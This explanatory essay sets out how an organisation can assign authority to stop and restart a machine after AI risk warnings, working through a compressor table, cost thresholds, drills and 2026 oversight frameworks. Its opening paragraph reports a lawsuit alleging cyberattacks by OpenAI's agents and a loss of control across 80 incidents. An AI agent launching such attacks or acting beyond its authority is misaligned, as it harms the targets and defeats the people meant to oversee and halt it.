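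Lawsuits may also reveal when a developer has refused a request to stop. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the lawsuit could require it to hand over internal messages, including any in which staff asked for a pause and didn't get one.

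## How an organisation can assign the authority

OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 pauses mostly leave out who ordered them and who allowed work to resume. A company can write down who has the authority to make each of these decisions before any warning arrives. For the compressor, this information fits in one table.

### An authority table for the compressor

The duty engineer in this table is on call day and night and reports to the company's head of safety, not to the plant manager. The probability bands are illustrative and would differ for a plant with different costs.

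| Chance of failure this shift | Action | Who may order it | Who must be told | Time limit | If nobody answers | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Log the estimate | No order needed | Nobody | None | The compressor keeps running | Does not apply |
| 0.1% to 2% | Check the compressor while it runs | Operator or shift supervisor | Technician | 2 hours | It keeps running, and the software logs the missed check | If the check leads to a stop: shift supervisor, once the duty engineer agrees |
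| 2% to 10% | Check it, and stop it unless the technician finds it sound | Operator, technician or shift supervisor | Technician, shift supervisor and duty engineer | 30 minutes | The control system stops it | Shift supervisor, once the duty engineer agrees |
| Above 10% | Stop it and clear the compressor hall | No order needed, but anyone may act sooner | Shift supervisor, duty engineer and plant manager | At once | The stop goes ahead | Plant manager, once the duty engineer and head of maintenance agree |
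| Any figure, if someone notices danger | Stop it | Anyone on site | Shift supervisor and duty engineer | At once | It stays stopped | Shift supervisor, once the duty engineer agrees |

The 2% boundary is the probability of failure at which the expected cost of a $20 million failure equals the $0.4 million cost of a stop. If a warning goes unanswered and nobody has looked at the machine, the compressor keeps running when the probability is below 2% and stops when it is above 2%.

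The other boundaries depend on the check. Suppose a check costs $20,000, takes half an hour and misses one fault in ten, and a failure is equally likely at any point in an eight-hour shift. Catching a fault in time saves $19.6 million, which is the loss minus the cost of the stop. A perfect, immediate check would be worthwhile if the probability of failure were above $20,000 / $19.6 million, or about 0.1%. Missed faults and a two-hour wait raise that threshold to about 0.15%, which the table rounds down.

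At higher risks, the compressor may fail during the check, or the technician may miss the fault. If a failure is on its way, checking first leads to an average cost, in millions of dollars, of

(1/16 × 20) + 15/16 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 20) = 3.46.

At a probability *p*, checking first therefore costs 0.02 + 3.46*p*, while stopping at once costs 0.4. The two costs are equal when *p* is about 11%, rounded to 10% in the table.

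At a 5% risk, checking first costs about $0.19 million on average, compared with $0.4 million for an immediate stop and $1 million for carrying on. But even with a check, about one in 130 of these warnings would end in a failure. The technician should therefore take readings from outside the compressor hall and be free to refuse to go closer. If the risk is between 2% and 10%, a refusal counts as no answer, so the compressor stops. A plant that can't check the machine from a distance should stop it at a 2% risk.

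### Why restarting takes more people than stopping

Anyone on site can stop the compressor, but restarting it requires the duty engineer's agreement. A needless stop costs $0.4 million, while a mistaken restart can cost $20 million.

SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025), from a US national laboratory in California, has a stronger version of this asymmetry. Any worker may stop work that threatens imminent danger, and a person told to stop must do so even if the hazard is only a perceived one. Restarting after such a stop takes several steps:

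1. The supervisor updates the safety controls to reflect what the investigation found.
2. The department or division head, the local safety coordinator and the chief safety officer must all agree to the restart.
3. An associate laboratory director authorises it.
4. The manager of the building or area grants a release.
5. The associate director confirms the release before work begins.

Supervisors can resolve less serious stops themselves. Berkeley Lab, another US national laboratory, also distinguishes a formal stop from a pause. Someone who is unsure about a task can pause, find out what they need to know and carry on without approval, which keeps the formal process for cases that need it.

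A demanding restart causes delay, and SLAC sets no fixed deadline for these steps. If waiting for signatures cost the plant another $0.4 million in output, the break-even probability would double to 4%. The company would then be right to ignore some warnings that it should act on now, so most restarts in the table need only one agreement besides the supervisor's order.

The *Stop Work Standard* (2026) at SURF, an underground laboratory in South Dakota, tells department directors, managers and supervisors to "fully support" staff who stop work, and lets them authorise a restart when one is required. Letting them authorise the restart may be quicker, but the person who allows work to resume may also be responsible for the schedule.

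### A decision-maker outside production

The duty engineer's job is to keep the day's output from influencing the restart decision, as NASA's technical authorities were meant to keep the shuttle's schedule from influencing theirs. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people, who would cost $0.75 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. Ignoring a 5% warning instead of checking the machine costs about $0.8 million on average, so the posts would pay for themselves if they prevented one such mistake a year. Several plants could also share the engineers.

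An outsider may know the machine less well than the crew does, and may be too cautious because he would share the blame for a failure but loses nothing while the compressor stands idle. The plant manager should therefore be able to appeal to the company's chief engineer, who must answer within a few hours while the machine stays off. An appeal is more useful if the person hearing it has not yet taken a position. At SLAC, anyone who thinks a restart is unjustified can appeal, but the appeal goes to the associate director and the chief safety officer, who have both already signed the restart form.

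### Triggers that people agree on in advance

Aid agencies use pre-agreed triggers to release money before a disaster. The Red Cross's early action protocols set a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a budget in advance. For floods in Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations used two triggers. Agencies would prepare when a longer-range forecast showed more than a 50% chance of severe flooding, and start handing out aid when a five-day forecast of the river's level crossed its threshold. Both thresholds were crossed that July, and the UN's emergency fund provided about $5.2 million. The compressor table has a similar structure, with a cheap step at a low threshold and an expensive one at a higher threshold. The agencies also accept in advance that they will sometimes act unnecessarily.

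Regulators use "traffic-light" rules for earthquakes that drilling can cause. In England, a company fracturing rock to extract gas had to stop injecting fluid for at least 18 hours after an earthquake of magnitude 0.5 or more. The rule was clear and easy to check, but the pause could come too late. At Preston New Road in Lancashire, an earthquake of magnitude 2.9 struck in August 2019, almost three days after the last injection. A trigger works only if the action it sets off has time to take effect, so the compressor's limits must allow for the minutes the machine takes to run down.

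When a US nuclear reactor fails to meet a condition of safe operation, a federal rule applied by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the operator to shut it down or follow a remedy already in its technical specifications. If no remedy is available or the operator doesn't complete it, the standard specifications require the operator to begin a shutdown within one hour. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Revise LCO 3.0.3* (2021), a draft proposal from the nuclear industry, counted 52 immediate shutdowns of this kind in about 1,000 reactor-years. About half of the shutdowns begun under the one-hour rule ended with the reactor shut down. An orderly shutdown takes hours, and operators can cancel it if they fix the problem first.

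A trigger can't account for circumstances its designers didn't foresee. The one-hour rule, for example, applies even when the fault is minor. The compressor table guards against the opposite mistake, where the model rates a real danger as small, by letting anyone stop the machine whatever the estimate. But nobody can cancel a stop when the estimate is above 10%, which will sometimes be costly.

### When the deadline passes

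In the 2% to 10% band, the compressor stops if nobody reports within 30 minutes that it is sound. OpenAI's August rule for alarms about its agents also made stopping the default after 30 minutes. This default prevents anyone from keeping the compressor running by not answering the phone, and it protects a junior operator who can't reach anyone senior at night.

Some stops will happen only because a message didn't reach the technician. If the plant gets 20 warnings a year, each giving a 5% chance of failure, and two go unanswered, stopping the machine by default both times costs $0.8 million, while leaving it running would cost $2 million on average. The plant can reduce the number of these stops by phoning a second technician after ten minutes, which is cheaper than lengthening the deadline.

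### Changing the target and keeping the log

Suppose a shift's target is 800 units and a stop takes up two of its eight hours. If the target stays at 800, the crew has to work a third faster for the other six hours, which creates a new danger. Cutting the target to 600 lets the crew keep to its normal pace. Waiving the target would be simpler, but it would give a crew that had fallen behind a reason to stop. With a proportional cut, a crew working at 90% of the planned pace still finishes at 90% of its target.

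The manager's own target needs slightly different treatment. If the company credits him with nine tenths of what he would lose from a stop, his personal threshold in the earlier example falls from 20% to the company's 2%. Someone in sales also has to warn the customer, because changing the crew's target doesn't change the delivery date. The company still needs to promise that nobody will face reprisals for stopping.

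The log should record every warning, including those that led to no action. Each entry should include the estimate, the model version, the threshold in force, who received the warning and when, who decided how to respond and why, and what the technician found. SLAC's *Stop Work Form* (2025) has a useful space for the person who stopped the work to describe the hazard in their own words, and it also usefully records when each manager learned of it. But departments have to keep completed forms for only 90 days, which is too short for studying rare failures.

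Ignored warnings are especially informative because they show how often the machine fails when nobody intervenes. A company that logged fewer of them to limit its legal exposure would struggle to check its threshold.

### Three proposals from 2026

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for describing who oversees an AI system. It separates the task from its oversight, and divides oversight into correcting single outputs as they occur, fixing the system over time, and enforcing rules. For each kind, an organisation writes down who monitors the system, what signals they receive, how they decide, and what authority they have, such as the power to halt it. Gaube and colleagues also ask whether overseers are willing to intervene and what downsides intervening would have.

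Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, completing it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but does not show that it reduces harm in a working organisation. Gaube and colleagues mention that productivity targets can undermine oversight, but the template concentrates on authority over the AI system, so a plant would have to add its own entry for who may set a target aside.

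*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) focuses on the difference between written and actual authority. It describes each decision right by who acts, what they may do, what they may do it to, where the right applies, and what policy justifies it. The last element is a score for how far practice departs from the rule. In the paper's example, a company's policy lets a new regional director approve large discounts, but the sales staff still go to her predecessor, and the software may still list him as the approver. The paper also mentions a case in which staff have informally changed a robot's safety settings to meet a production target.

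Shariff would measure the gap using decision logs, communication patterns and interviews. At the compressor, the logs might show that operators phoned the plant manager before 14 of 40 stops they could have ordered alone, a divergence of 35%. He would accept a score only after people from the business, technical and governance sides had each confirmed part of it. He says nobody has tested any of his instruments yet, though he is planning a pilot. The decision log seems the best place to start, since studying employees' messages raises privacy problems, which he acknowledges.

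*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* specifies how much weight an AI's recommendation should get. The organisation acts on

*w* × the AI's recommendation + (1 − *w*) × the recommendation of an independently validated method.

The organisation updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and *w* falls as a quantity called Belief-at-Risk rises. Belief-at-Risk is the product of three factors: the uncertainty of the organisation's beliefs, one plus a measure of how sharply those beliefs have just changed, and the expected loss. An organisation that is completely certain therefore has a Belief-at-Risk of zero, even if it is wrong.

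The evidence comes from simulated markets and a replay of historical market data, not from a working organisation. In the simulations, the adaptive policy scored better than five simpler ones in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the validated method did slightly better. The score rewarded what the adaptive policy was designed to achieve. On investment performance alone, the policy only tied with a simple confidence threshold in average rank.

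Averaging decisions works for investments, but a plant can't carry out half a stop, so it could average probabilities instead. Suppose the AI predicts a 5% risk, the plant's older method predicts 1%, and anything beyond a routine check requires a combined figure above 2%. The combined figure passes 2% only if the AI's weight is above 25%. After a run of false alarms, an automatic update could push the weight below that level, and a 5% warning would then trigger no more than a routine check. Whoever controls the weight therefore has much of the authority over the stop, and the authority table should name that person.

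### Needless and dangerous stops

Letting everyone stop the compressor catches more real faults but also causes more needless stops, and managers may object that it will hardly ever run. Suppose three people watch it, each would notice 60% of real faults, and each would wrongly stop it on 1% of shifts. If they judge independently, letting any of them stop it raises the share of faults caught from 60% to 94% and the share of shifts with a needless stop from 1% to 3%. The extra stops add about $8,000 to the average cost of a shift. Catching the additional faults saves more than this if a real fault occurs on at least about one shift in 800. On a more reliable machine, the extra stops would cost more than they save, and the managers' objection would be correct.

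Stopping can also be dangerous. The Technical Specifications Task Force argues that taking a reactor quickly from full power to cold shutdown uses many systems and increases the chance of human error. It quotes NRC guidance that a reactor is safest when shut down or running at power, and that moving between the two adds risk. The draft would therefore allow up to 24 hours before a shutdown if the problem was unplanned and operators assessed and managed the risk. In notes of a later discussion, the NRC lists a requirement that operators document why it is acceptable to keep running.

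The compressor calculation can include the risk that stopping causes an accident. A 0.5% chance of a $20 million accident adds $0.1 million to the cost of a stop and raises the break-even probability to 2.5%. Some equipment needs a default other than stopping. If the compressor supplied a hospital with oxygen, the safe response might be to switch to a reserve supply first. Engineers should define the safe state for each machine before anyone sets the deadline.

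### Blurred responsibility and moving thresholds

When several people may stop a machine, each may assume that someone else will. The hiring case that Gaube and colleagues describe shows the same problem with only two overseers. The remedy is to allow many people to act but require one of them to do so. For a warning between 2% and 10%, the shift supervisor should have to arrange the check, while the operator and technician can act without the supervisor. An operator who doesn't act then breaks no rule, unless she noticed a danger and kept quiet.

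A more serious objection is that people who dislike stopping will change the threshold, since those who ask for a looser limit are usually those who lose money when work stops. Before the August 2019 earthquake, Cuadrilla, the company working at Preston New Road, had called for a limit higher than magnitude 0.5. The cover form of the nuclear industry's proposal lists its benefit as "Avoids a Plant Shutdown". Neither example shows that the existing limit was right, and the nuclear industry has a reasonable safety argument.

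At the compressor, someone could get the same result without changing the 2%, by redefining a failure, dropping a noisy sensor or giving the AI's prediction less weight. The duty engineer's department should therefore have to approve any of these changes. Before it does, engineers should run the new settings on the past year's data and report which stops would not have happened and what technicians found at each one.

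The log can also reveal quiet adjustments. Estimates just below 2% should be about as common as estimates just above it. If 38 of the 50 estimates between 1.8% and 2.2% are below 2%, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and somebody should find out what changed.

### Drills and counts

To test whether the table works at night, the safety department runs drills in which it sends a realistic 5% warning without notice and records how long the technician takes to respond and whether the duty engineer answers the phone. Stopping the real compressor for practice would cost $0.4 million, so the plant should rehearse the stop just before planned maintenance or, as nuclear operators do, in a simulator. In some drills, the plant manager should press for an early restart, because refusing him is the hardest part of the duty engineer's job.

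A few successful drills are only weak evidence of a low failure rate. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Drills are more useful for finding particular faults, such as an out-of-date phone number or a supervisor who believes she needs permission to act.

The company should also count how often people use the authority. Every few months it can compare each shift's warnings, checks finished on time, stops, faults found, overdue restarts and reduced targets. If a shift makes no stops, the machine may be healthy or the crew may be afraid to stop it, and the number of warnings helps show which. If the day shift stopped the compressor after 12 of 40 similar warnings and the night shift after 3 of 40, a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. The night crew might lack a technician, or its supervisor might discourage stops, so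 someone from outside production should ask the crew why it stops the compressor less often. The company shouldn't set a goal for the number of stops, because crews could meet it by stopping sound machines or by ignoring warnings.
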